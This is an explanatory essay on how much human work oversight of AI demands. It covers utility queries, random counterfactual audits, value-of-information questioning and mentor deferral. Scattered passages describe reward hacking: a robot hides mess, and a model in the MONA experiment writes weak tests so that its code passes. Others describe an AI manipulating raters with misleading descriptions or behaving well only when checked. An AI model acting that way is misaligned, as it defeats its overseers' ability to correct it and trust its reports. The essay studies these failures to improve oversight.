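# The burden of human evaluation and the practicality of human-in-the-loop oversight of AI

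## Humans in, on and out of the loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring what a system does and produces, and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. In their account, oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less frequent and less severe, so a person who watches but changes nothing does not count as effective oversight. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and weapons design worked on the same problem for decades before anyone studied it in modern AI.

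Designers cannot write down in advance everything a system should take into account, which is one reason to want a person involved. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an entry from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, describes a program that buys any asset whose price it predicts will rise by tomorrow. The program would follow this rule even if the asset were frozen, or the purchase were illegal or politically disastrous, though a person would object. But a person's time is expensive and their answers come slowly, while a machine can produce decisions all day.

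### Utility functions, and asking for the numbers

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Suppose a software assistant has to get a traveller to a ten o'clock meeting in another city and finds three plans: a train the evening before with a night in a hotel, an early flight, and an overnight bus. The function might give 80 to arriving rested the night before, 90 to arriving on time by the morning flight, 30 to arriving on time after a sleepless night on the bus, and 0 to missing the meeting.

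The flight has the best outcome on the list, but it is risky. If the assistant puts the chance of a serious delay at 20%, the flight is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72 on average, and the train, which the assistant treats as certain, is worth 80. So the assistant books the train. In general, an agent of this kind picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

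where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, *P* is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action, and *U* is the utility function.

The formula needs probabilities and utilities. The probabilities are forecasts, and a machine with good data may be better at those than the traveller is. The utilities depend on what the traveller wants. No rule that a designer builds in to compute them (subtract so much per euro, so much per hour of lost sleep) will include the daughter's birthday dinner that the traveller would miss by leaving the evening before.

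A utility-querying agent leaves that part to a person. It forecasts the outcomes itself, describes each one, and asks the traveller for the number. Each request is a query, and the three travel plans need four queries, one per outcome. A proposal on the web forum LessWrong would steer a very capable AI this way. The method is attractive because the decision can take account of the birthday dinner, which no programmer thought of, provided the assistant's description makes clear which evening the traveller would lose.

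### Who has to say yes

The same assistant can work under three arrangements, which differ in what happens between choosing the train and paying for it.

With a human in the loop, the assistant fills in the booking and waits for the traveller's approval before buying the ticket. With a human on the loop, the assistant buys the ticket at once and notifies the traveller, who can cancel it if the notice arrives in time and they read it. Under full autonomy, the assistant buys the ticket without supervision, and the traveller may learn of the purchase from their credit card statement.

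Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) quotes the 2012 definition from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which says that a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. In DiNapoli's summary, a person on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and "off the loop" means that no person is involved.

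Current AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, have brought a similar division into office software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts them into five levels by the user's role. At level four the user is an approver, and the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission for a consequential action. At level five the user is an observer who can only read an activity log or use an emergency off switch.

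The approver's level shows that one product can combine these arrangements. An assistant may search timetables without asking anyone but ask for approval before it spends money. Passing a decision to a person instead of settling it automatically is called escalation, and how often people have to decide depends heavily on where the designer sets the threshold for it. Using a threshold also requires the system to identify which of its actions are serious.

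A person in or on the loop may have little real control, although being in the loop formally gives them more. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Gaube and colleagues explain why: to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough power to change it. A traveller who gets the cancellation notice after the train has left has neither the time nor the means to intervene, and an overseer in that position is responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

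### Judgements in training and approvals in use

"Human in the loop" also has a wider meaning, which causes a lot of confusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three separate traditions. In aviation the human is an operator who prevents accidents, and in the weapons debate it is someone who authorises an attack. In machine learning it is often someone who labels examples or rates answers to train a model, and who may never see the finished system act.

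In the machine-learning sense, human oversight takes place during training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of ways that learning systems can go wrong, illustrates this with an office-cleaning robot. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Doing this for each of the thousands of practice runs would take too long, so they use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot then has an incentive to hide the mess instead of cleaning it up.

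The survey suggests limiting careful inspections to a small share of the robot's runs. The robot gets the true reward on those runs, perhaps selecting the ones that would teach it the most, and learns to predict the reward on the rest. When this works, it is because a judgement used for training does not have to be about the current case. A single rating of a clean office can influence how the robot treats every later office, and it can arrive a week late without doing any harm.

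An approval at run time, while the system is in use, settles only one action, and the system must wait for it before acting. A wrong approval lets through one bad action, such as a mistaken booking, whereas a wrong rating in training can teach the system a bad habit that it will repeat for every user, if similar ratings point the same way. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers may also feed users' approvals back into training. A careless approval can then both let through a bad action and contribute to a bad habit.

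Run-time oversight looks like the harder of the two to staff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, says that overseeing every action of a very powerful model will take too much human effort in training, and even more so in deployment. It says that limited human effort should be enough for average behaviour, but that a small sample of checks can easily miss rare failures. It proposes giving most of the checking to a learned evaluator, an AI system trained to give the judgement a person would have given. The plan says this evaluator will be less accurate than the human oversight it replaces, and typically weaker than the system it judges.

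### Judging an action, judging its consequences

The machine could ask the traveller to judge an action ("Should I book the 07:10 flight?") or a consequence ("How good would it be to arrive at nine, on four hours' sleep, with 240 euros gone?"). To judge the consequence, the traveller only has to estimate *U* in the formula above, because the machine supplies the probabilities. Judging the action requires the traveller to estimate the whole sum, including possible delays.

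Neither judging actions nor judging their consequences is simply easier. To judge an action well, a person has to foresee what it will lead to, while judging a described consequence requires trusting the description. If the assistant leaves out that the fare is non-refundable, the traveller rates an outcome that will not occur. Somebody also has to decide where the description stops, because consequences have no natural end. Missing the meeting might lose the traveller a contract, but winning that contract might have ended the traveller's marriage.

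Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often judges actions roughly by what happens afterwards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a danger in this. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, with rewards at both steps. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but weak tests, all with the same expected output, so that almost any code would pass. The MONA method instead rewards each step only on its own merits plus an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be later. The model trained this way received less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

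Judging actions in advance can remove an incentive for the system to rig the later results. However, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. The method also does not help with a single bad action that looks good to the person rating it.

### What a judgement costs

The complaint that people cannot keep up with AI covers three different problems: the number of judgements the system needs, the time each one takes, and the possibility that the person will get the answer wrong however long they take. The third is a different kind of problem because records of working time don't show it.

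The total time a person spends overseeing a system is the number of consultations multiplied by the time each one takes. If the travel assistant needed scores for 1,000 outcomes and the traveller took 30 seconds over each, the trip would take more than eight hours to plan. Fewer consultations leave more time for each. Christiano's entry describes a system that consults a person on a tiny random fraction of its decisions, for example 0.001%, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. That is ten consultations in a million decisions, so the person can take hours over each. The time saved depends entirely on how good the predictions are.

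Correctness does not trade off so neatly. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the grandmaster Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use it as an example of an action whose value no human overseer could have predicted, so adding more grandmasters as overseers would not obviously have helped.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) draws the line in much the same place. It classes mistakes as tractable when they come from a lack of time, attention or care, and as fundamental when people judge hard tasks poorly even with perfect information and extended time. The boundary is blurry, though, because some questions would take a reviewer a month of research to answer, which is too long for most purposes.

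Human oversight may be impractical because it is too expensive or too slow. It is too expensive when the total time spent on judgements costs more than anyone will pay. Even a single judgement can be too slow if the decision is urgent. For example, a traveller has time to think about an airline fare that is held for a day, but not about one that expires in two minutes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises both problems when discussing robots that check risky experiments with a person. The robot may need to try too many things, or try them too fast, for anyone to judge, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

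Human review may also be impractical because it is too careless to protect anyone. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who face one permission prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. From outside, this kind of review looks practical, because it is quick and the log records human approval for every action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls approval of AI-written work without comprehension meaningless. That is a little strong for a train ticket, since a traveller can notice the wrong date without understanding the booking software, but it seems about right for a change to the code that trains the next AI model.

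Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI well when people lack the time or ability to check everything directly. In the cleaning-robot example the limit is time, since the user could judge the office if they had a few hours to inspect it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on ability, and defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues think the field has prepared for limits on ability when limits on time will become a problem first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes three quarters or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

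## The argument that asking about every consequence demands too much human work

A programmer who does not know how to write one function can still run the rest of the program by setting a breakpoint at the missing function, finding a sensible return value by hand and typing it into the debugger. The LessWrong proposal for a utility-querying agent treats an AI's utility function the same way. The AI pauses whenever it needs a utility and resumes planning once a person supplies the number.

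The proposal's author sees two advantages. Nobody has to write human values into code, because people judge the outcomes directly, and people get repeated chances to correct the AI, because it has to keep asking them. The author also expects people to answer slowly, and suggests that the AI learn a fast approximation of their judgments from the answers it already has, use it to make a plan, and then ask people about the results of that plan. The AI would also ask when it was particularly unsure how good an outcome was, and perhaps whenever the impact would be large.

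Without the approximation, the design invites an obvious objection:

1. To choose well, the agent needs a utility for every outcome that its options could lead to.
2. Real decisions have a very large number of possible outcomes.
3. Every utility requires a fresh human judgement.
4. A judgement takes a person minutes, and people have limited working hours.
5. So people cannot supply all the judgements, and designers will have to take them out of the loop.

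### Counting the hours

Suppose an assistant makes 200 decisions a day with 50 possible outcomes each, and a person needs two minutes to read and score an outcome. That comes to 10,000 judgements and 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours of human work a day. The owner would need 42 people on eight-hour shifts to run one assistant. In general, the daily human work is

$$H = D \times N \times q \times t,$$

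where *D* is the number of decisions a day, *N* the number of outcomes per decision, *q* the share of outcomes that need a fresh human judgement, and *t* the time each judgement takes. The example sets *q* at 1.

*N* grows very quickly when the assistant plans ahead. If it considers 50 options at each of three steps, there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 outcomes for a single decision. At two minutes each, one person would need about 4,167 hours to score them, or about two years of forty-hour weeks. The table keeps the 200 decisions a day and varies the other numbers.

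| Outcomes per decision | Share that people judge | Time per judgement | Judgements a day | Human hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | all | 2 minutes | 10,000 | 333 |
| 50 | all | 10 seconds | 10,000 | 28 |
| 125,000 | all | 2 minutes | 25 million | 833,333 |
| 125,000 | all | 10 seconds | 25 million | 69,444 |
| 125,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 minutes | 250 | 8.3 |

Cutting the time from two minutes to ten seconds divides the work by twelve, but one more step of planning multiplies it by fifty. In the table, only cutting the share of outcomes that people judge reduces the work for three-step planning to roughly what one person could do. That share, one in 100,000 or 0.001%, is the fraction Christiano used to illustrate how rarely a system might consult a person about its decisions.

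### Whether every outcome needs its own judgement

An agent can often choose correctly without knowing every utility, because a missing utility matters only if it could change which action is best. In the travel example, suppose the traveller has already rated arriving by train the evening before at 80 and missing the meeting at 0, on a scale from 0 to 100. The early flight has a 20% chance of a serious delay, which would make the traveller miss the meeting. Even if the traveller rated arriving on time by air at 100, the flight's expected utility would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, which only equals the train's. So the assistant can book the train without asking about the flight.

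The figure of 125,000 also depends on judging every combination of three steps separately. If the value of a plan were the sum of the values of its steps, a person could score the 50 options at each step separately. That would take 150 judgements, or five hours instead of two years. The values of steps in real plans rarely add up this way. For example, a hotel near the station is useful to someone who takes the evening train but not to someone who flies in the morning. If steps affect each other's value only in pairs, there are three pairs of steps with 2,500 combinations each, so 7,500 judgements would be enough. That is still 250 hours of work for one decision, but it avoids most of the 125,000 judgements. The number needed depends on how much the steps interact.

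Answers can also be reused. A traveller who has said how bad it is to arrive on four hours' sleep should not have to say so again for every trip, and a system that predicts a person's answers could skip many new questions too. The LessWrong proposal relies on such predictions for most of its planning. If the assistant planned using predicted answers and then asked the person about one predicted result per decision, 200 decisions would take six hours and forty minutes of human time. That is a lot for a travel assistant, but it might be reasonable for a system that runs a hospital's supply chain.

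So the objection works against an agent that asks about everything, which the proposal's author did not have in mind. A critic of the actual proposal has to show that the approximation would be too inaccurate or that the remaining questions would be too hard to answer.

### Describing a future to the person who rates it

The comments under the proposal mostly discuss the second of these. One commenter pointed out that the AI cannot communicate the whole predicted history of the universe, so it has to choose a compact description. That description might score well because the plan is good, or because the description leaves out the bad parts and uses persuasive language. The commenter suggested having the person report their happiness every day, and rewarding the part of the AI that writes descriptions only for how closely the earlier scores match the later reports. But the commenter doubted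 that this would be enough, because it would miss harm that arrives late or is never discovered, and the AI might get happy reports by manipulating the person directly.

The author admitted overlooking the problem and added a rule that people may refuse to score a description that is too large to understand or too vague to judge. For example, a person should refuse to score a future in which the AI makes very many paperclips, because the description leaves out whether Earth survives. An acceptable description would add that the world survives, that the AI does not take over, that no creature is tortured and that creatures are generally satisfied.

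Refusal protects people only from omissions they notice, and a traveller may well not notice that a description doesn't say the fare is non-refundable. The longer description of the paperclip future helps only if its extra details are true, and the person scoring it usually cannot check them.

Refusals also take time, because the person has to read a description before rejecting it, and the AI gets no score from it. If people refused three descriptions out of four, each usable score would take four queries on average, and the 333 hours in the first example would become 1,333. Making a vague description more complete also makes it longer, which can make it too long for a person to understand. Some futures may have no description that is both short enough and complete enough.

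An AI that gets no score for a possible future must either avoid it or go ahead without permission. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they do not understand it. If they always reject such proposals, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. Always refusing therefore sacrifices little with a travel assistant, whose plans people can nearly always follow, but a lot with an AI that people want precisely because it can think of things they cannot.

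Another commenter worried about the concepts an AI would use to describe the future. Suppose a Go-playing AI represents only board positions, and its owner has to tell it which ones are good. The owner can give high scores to obviously won positions and low scores to all others, and the AI will play reasonably well. The commenter considered this the optimistic case. An AI in the real world starts from raw sensor readings and builds whatever internal categories help it. These categories may be alien to people, and the AI might work well without representing the things people care about.

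The author replied that the scheme requires only interpretability, meaning that people can read what the AI represents. The commenter objected that people can read only the concepts an AI has learned, and that AIs do not learn the right ones by default. They may also learn spurious concepts that fit past data but fail in new situations. The author answered that people could translate their own concepts into the AI's terms, and that the AI's model of the world is not very interpretable if people with full access to it cannot tell whether it predicts the world's destruction. The author added that people could refuse to score any description that uses alien concepts, so that the AI would have to find familiar ones to get any scores.

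The first answer is nearly true by definition, and all the difficulty remains in making the AI interpretable. The second is more interesting, but it directly shapes only the AI's descriptions, not its concepts. An AI could learn to use words like "satisfied" in sentences that people accept while meaning something slightly different by them. Hiring more people to score the sentences would not reveal the difference.

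### When a person's advisers also have to ask

Christiano made the case about workload more forcefully at the end of 2015, while arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and a task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders that each have a limited scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and he calls an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own a sovereign.

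Christiano preferred what he called an act-based agent, which mostly predicts what a person would tell it to do. He objected that a genie needs people to be involved in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The problem would be worse if people needed AI advisers to make those decisions well, and the advisers needed people to make decisions for them. Human effort could then grow exponentially, rather than just by a factor of a hundred.

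Suppose a person consults *k* advisers before each decision, and each adviser has to refer its question to a person with probability *p*. Each human decision then creates *m* = *kp* further ones on average. After *n* rounds of this, the expected total is

$$1+m+m^2+\dots+m^n.$$

With three advisers who always have to ask, *m* is 3, and five rounds produce 364 human decisions instead of one. At two minutes each, they take about twelve hours. But if each adviser asks only one time in five, *m* is 0.6, and the total averages at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 decisions, no matter how many rounds there are.

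Christiano's warning therefore holds only if each decision creates, on average, more than one further decision. With three advisers, that means they ask more than a third of the time. This rate seems plausible for an organisation that uses AI at every level and requires a human signature for everything, but much less so if the advisers mainly look up facts.

Christiano was more relaxed about slow individual decisions, writing in an essay on act-based agents, also on Arbital, that it seems fine for a person to take a few days over a decision that an AI can make in a few seconds. The person can get help from other AI systems or delegate the decision to people they trust, such as engineers at the company that built the system. The supply of human judgement is therefore more flexible than the objection assumes. Still, an AI that makes a decision every three seconds makes 86,400 in the three days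 a person might spend on one, so the approach works only if very few decisions need that much care.

### Small tasks and small effects

Yudkowsky thought a genie could be much easier to build safely than an AI that acts well on its own judgement. The genie would not try to forecast the distant future. People would choose short-term goals they expect to have good long-term results, and the genie would carry them out. In the earlier example, a task that ends after one step has 50 outcomes to consider, while three-step planning has 125,000.

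But limiting the assistant's task leaves people to foresee the consequences themselves. A traveller who orders a ticket for the evening train has to remember the birthday dinner, because the assistant no longer considers what else happens that evening. People make fewer but harder judgements, and they may get those wrong.

Yudkowsky also suggested making the AI avoid unnecessary effects and report any large effects it expects, so that people can check them. He accepted that some checks would be needless and that the AI would sometimes avoid effects nobody would have minded. In his example, a cautious AI asked for a burrito might make it safely without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. If one outcome in a hundred were large enough to report, the 10,000 daily judgements in the first example would fall to 100, which would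 take three hours and twenty minutes.

To do this, the AI needs a way to tell which effects are large. The LessWrong user chantiel, in *chantiel's shortform*, summarises one attempt to define low impact. Let *X* mean that someone switches the AI on, and take a long list of variables *v* that describe the world. The AI has a low impact if

$$P(v\mid X)\approx P(v\mid \neg X)$$

for every variable on the list, so that the forecast for each is about the same whether or not the AI is running. The definition protects only what is on the list or closely related to it. In reply to a worry about a world full of AI-controlled drones, chantiel suggests adding the number of such drones as a variable. Designers who have to think of each danger in this way are back to writing down in advance what matters, which asking people was supposed to avoid.

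A general measure of impact could lead the travel assistant to leave out the consequence the traveller would mind most. Booking the evening train changes little beyond one seat, one hotel room and some money. It also means missing the birthday dinner, but most measures would count that as a tiny effect, so the assistant would not report it.

Christiano had much the same doubt. He did not see how an AI could follow an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm, and he doubted that it could carry out orders well without a similar ability to predict the user. If he is right, a low-impact AI saves human work only when it already knows most of what it would need to answer the questions itself.

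Yudkowsky agreed that low impact is difficult. He wrote that a naive low-impact AI might rearrange the whole universe to minimise its measured impact. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the general difficulty as building an AI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill everything it could ever reach with pink cars. Arbital also lists open problems with asking the user, such as choosing what to ask about first and not manipulating the person who answers. The AI also has to recognise that a situation is ambiguous before it will ask.

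He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a genie. He also gave some probability to the possibility that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, in which case a sovereign would be only slightly harder. Neither he nor Christiano had a working system to test, and neither estimated how many checks a low-impact AI would request.

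### What a fresh judgement adds

Yudkowsky's strongest reason for continuing to ask people is that a sensible prediction can still be badly wrong. Yudkowsky (2015) imagines ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls, and the person is appalled by a mistake that the AI could have caught only by asking again.

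Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky describes an important remark that a person would make in at least one of a hundred rounds of instructions. An AI that always predicts the most likely response will leave the remark out every time, although each prediction looks reasonable. If the person had an independent 1% chance of making the remark in each round, the probability that they would make it at least once in a hundred rounds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

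Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had argued that failures to predict people correctly would mostly be regrettable and not catastrophic. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they do not want it to kill them. An AI that gets their wishes roughly right will keep asking and avoid manipulating them, and people can correct its remaining mistakes over time.

Yudkowsky's answer to this also raises a problem for real human approval. An AI that searches hard for plans people would approve may find one that would kill them but that they would approve by mistake. The AI would have predicted their approval correctly, so asking them about that decision would not stop the plan. With enough options to search through, the AI may find such a plan even if people rarely make this mistake.

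They also disagreed about how much an AI could learn from rejected plans. In Christiano's approach, which another Arbital page describes, people reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI learns from the rejections to avoid such effects in general. It should then need fewer human judgements as it learns. Christiano regarded this as an empirical question, but Yudkowsky worried that nobody would be able to settle it in time. A simple system might pass every test because the tests resemble its training, then fail in the first situation where failure is fatal. He was happy for researchers to try both approaches in parallel.

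### From too many questions to no people

Even where the arithmetic is right, designers do not have to take people out of the loop. A company that cannot pay 42 people to score every outcome may be able to pay one, who can make 240 two-minute judgements in an eight-hour day. The designers then have to choose which 240 outcomes that person sees. They may still prefer to have nobody, because competitors who do not wait for answers can move faster, but that is a problem of incentives rather than human capacity.

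In his act-based essay on Arbital, Christiano describes keeping people in the loop as a solution that should last, at most, until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is today. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that people are needed only where they have abilities that early AI systems lack, especially in understanding other people, and that a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to consult them. Yudkowsky thought such an AI could still need people to tell it which outcomes to aim for, because it could be better than any human at answering well-defined questions and still have the wrong values.

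## Mathematical models of how often an agent must ask

A company that can afford one reviewer must choose which 240 decisions that person sees each day. It can pick them at random, or the system can pick the ones where a human answer would help most. Researchers have modeled both approaches mathematically. The number of questions the system must ask in these models depends heavily on the assumptions, especially about how much it can learn about one situation from another and how reliably the person answers.

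### Acting on a predicted answer

Christiano's name for consulting a person on a tiny random fraction of decisions is "human in the counterfactual loop". Whenever the system would want human feedback on a decision, it does the following:

1. It predicts what a person would say about the decision if asked.
2. It acts on that prediction at once.
3. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
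4. On tails, nothing more happens. On heads, a person receives the case with its context and gives a real answer, which the system uses to improve its later predictions.

The system must not be able to tell how the coin will land, or it could predict carefully only when someone is going to check. Strictly speaking, no human is in the loop, because the system never waits for a person's answer, even on the decisions that people review. Human judgement matters only because the system tries to do what a person would have told it to do.

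Suppose the system makes 10 million decisions a day and people review 0.001% of them, or 100. If each review takes 20 minutes, that is about 33 hours of work a day, slightly more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. Reviewing every decision with the same care would take more than 400,000 people.

Christiano's entry on Arbital gives two reasons to keep some human reviews. Reviewers who step in once a century may forget what they are supposed to do, and the system needs examples of their answers to learn from. Neither reason requires many reviews per machine, since one team can serve thousands of machines that share the data. Training with reward models, which learn to predict human ratings, already uses a similar method.

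He also argues that with a very good predictor, every failure is either a prediction error or a mistake that the person would have made too. Developers could test part of this by recording the circumstances of past decisions and asking people to think about them at length. If the AI's predictions matched those considered answers more closely than people's hurried decisions did, the objection to automating the decisions would be much weaker.

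Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, explains why the reviews should be random. After its release, a model often encounters situations that differ from its training examples, or it has learned a coincidence in those examples that stops holding. But if any decision might be randomly picked for review, the reviewed decisions cannot differ systematically from the rest, so a model that does well on them must do well, on average, on all its decisions.

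### How long a rare error stays hidden

An average is a poor guide to disasters that happen once in a million decisions. The system in the example would cause ten of those a day. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being reviewed, so reviewers would see one about every 10,000 days, or 27 years, and about 100,000 would have happened by then. Because the review comes after the action, it would not prevent even the one that reviewers saw.

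If reviewers find no errors in *N* random decisions, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*N*. After a year of 100 reviews a day with no errors found, the true rate could still be 1 in 12,000, which is more than 800 errors a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million reviews with no errors, or 82 years at the same pace. Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day would find a one-in-a-million error about every 100 days, but it would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

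So protection against rare disasters has to come from the predictor, which may be able to provide it. Christiano points out that someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without ever having seen a box dropped. But random audits mostly test common cases, so they provide little evidence about whether the predictor gets the rare ones right.

The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists other problems that random selection does not solve. A system may behave badly while it is still adjusting to a new kind of situation. Training may also produce a system that aims at something other than accurate prediction but has behaved the same as an accurate predictor in every case so far. The post adds the condition that the system's prediction must not influence the answer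 it is checked against. Otherwise a prediction can make itself come true, as when everyone believes a forecast that a share price will collapse. For audits, this means reviewers should judge a case before they learn what the system decided.

### Asking when the answer is worth its cost

Instead of leaving the choice to chance, the system can ask when it expects the answer to be useful. Decision theorists have had a rule for this since the 1960s. The value of information is the amount by which an answer would improve the decision on average, and the agent should ask only if this exceeds the cost of the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to AI agents. In the notation used earlier, the value of a question *q* with possible answers *y* is

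$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,\max_a EU(a\mid y)-\max_a EU(a).$$

The first term is the expected utility of the best action once the agent has the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the expected utility of the best action without asking.

Suppose the travel assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the traveller has plans for the evening before the meeting, which would cut the value of the train from 80 to 30. The train is then worth an average of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75, and the flight is still worth 72, so the assistant books the train if it doesn't ask. If it asks, there is a 90% chance that the traveller is free and takes the train, worth 80, and a 10% chance that the assistant books the flight instead, worth 72. Asking raises the average to 79.2, so the question is worth 4.2 points. If the chance of other plans were only 1%, the question would be worth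 0.42 points and might not justify an interruption.

Many existing agents ask the user a question whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This ignores the stakes, since an agent that is 80% sure treats an animal in a guessing game the same as a medical diagnosis. Dong and colleagues tested their method on both of these tasks, valuing a correct diagnosis ten times as much as a correct animal, and on choosing flights and shopping online. They also varied the penalty for asking a question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It needs no tuned threshold, but someone still has to decide how much a question burdens the user, in the same units as the harm from a wrong diagnosis or a bad flight.

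A more serious weakness is that the agent calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs. If the assistant has never considered that the traveller might have plans, it gives that possibility a probability of zero and calculates that asking has no value, so the traveller misses the birthday dinner. The rule saves questions when the agent knows what it is unsure about, but it doesn't lead the agent to ask about possibilities it has overlooked.

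*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models an agent that can escalate at any moment while generating an answer. When continuing carries little penalty, a simple rule that ignores the option of waiting escalates too often at the start, because the agent would soon have learned more by itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) allows for a person who is not always available. In its case study, purchasing agents can search six documents or ask a scripted human, whose availability is only 0.25 in some runs. The script always returns the true answer, which makes asking look better than it would be with a real person.

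### Learning preferences from yes-or-no questions

The objection in the LessWrong debate concerned how many utilities people would have to supply. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, measured how many an agent needs in small simulated problems. A Markov decision process models a series of decisions in which each action earns a reward and leads, with some probability, to a new state. Their agent knows these probabilities but has only a lower and an upper limit for each reward, so it has to ask a user for anything more precise.

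The agent chooses its plan by minimax regret, which means it picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. A plan's regret is how much worse it is than the best plan. For example, suppose a traveller would rate hotel A somewhere between 50 and 90 and hotel B at exactly 70. Either choice could have a regret of up to 20. The agent asks, "Is hotel A worth at least 70?" If the answer is yes, it books A, and otherwise it books B. One answer reduces the largest possible regret to zero, although the agent still knows A's value only to within a 20-point range.

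Regan and Boutilier's agent asks questions of this type, and each answer halves the range for one reward. It tends to ask about rewards that have a wide range and matter a lot to its current plan or to the plan that might beat it. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remaining. It reached a nearly optimal plan in fewer than 50 questions and used the rest to prove that the plan was good enough.

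The savings were larger in a more structured problem, dividing computing resources between two servers. It had 900 combinations of state and action, but the agent came close to zero regret after 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the combinations. A more conventional cautious agent, which prepared for the worst possible rewards, asked about 68% of them.

This is good evidence that an agent can choose well without a number for every outcome, but it doesn't show that few questions would remain in a large problem. If the 12% carried over to the 125,000 outcomes in the earlier example, a person would still have to answer questions about 15,000 of them, which would take about 42 hours at ten seconds each. They would not have to repeat this for every decision, because the agent could reuse the same rewards as long as the person's preferences stayed the same.

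The simulated users also always answered correctly. One wrong "yes" would permanently rule out the true value, and the agent would be certain of a plan that might be bad. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

### Deferring to a mentor

In a second line of research, the agent asks a mentor what to do rather than how good an outcome would be. This is meant to prevent irreversible mistakes. An ordinary learning system finds out that an action is bad by trying it, which is too late if the action crashes a car.

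*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent designed to handle dangers its designers have not thought of. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. If it is 95% pessimistic, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It tends to defer to a mentor when it thinks the mentor might do much better than this plan, and it always defers when even its best plan could be worthless.

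Suppose the agent has never deleted a customer database. One of its models matches the real world exactly, except that deleting the database would reduce all future rewards to zero. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this model, because the two worlds differ only after a deletion. As long as the model is among those the agent considers, deleting the database looks worthless, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that it never becomes the first to delete the database is at least

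$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w},$$

where β is the degree of pessimism and *w* is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start. If *w* is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999%.

The same argument works for a wide range of events, and designers do not have to name them. This makes it much more attractive than the definition of low impact that needed a list of every variable worth protecting. But the guarantee only covers events that have never happened, so it no longer applies if the mentor deletes the database once.

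Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Both proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true behaviour are among the models the agent considers. Neither proof limits how long this takes, so the agent might defer constantly for longer than anyone would run it. In general, the agent requires too much computation to build.

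### What "sublinear queries" means

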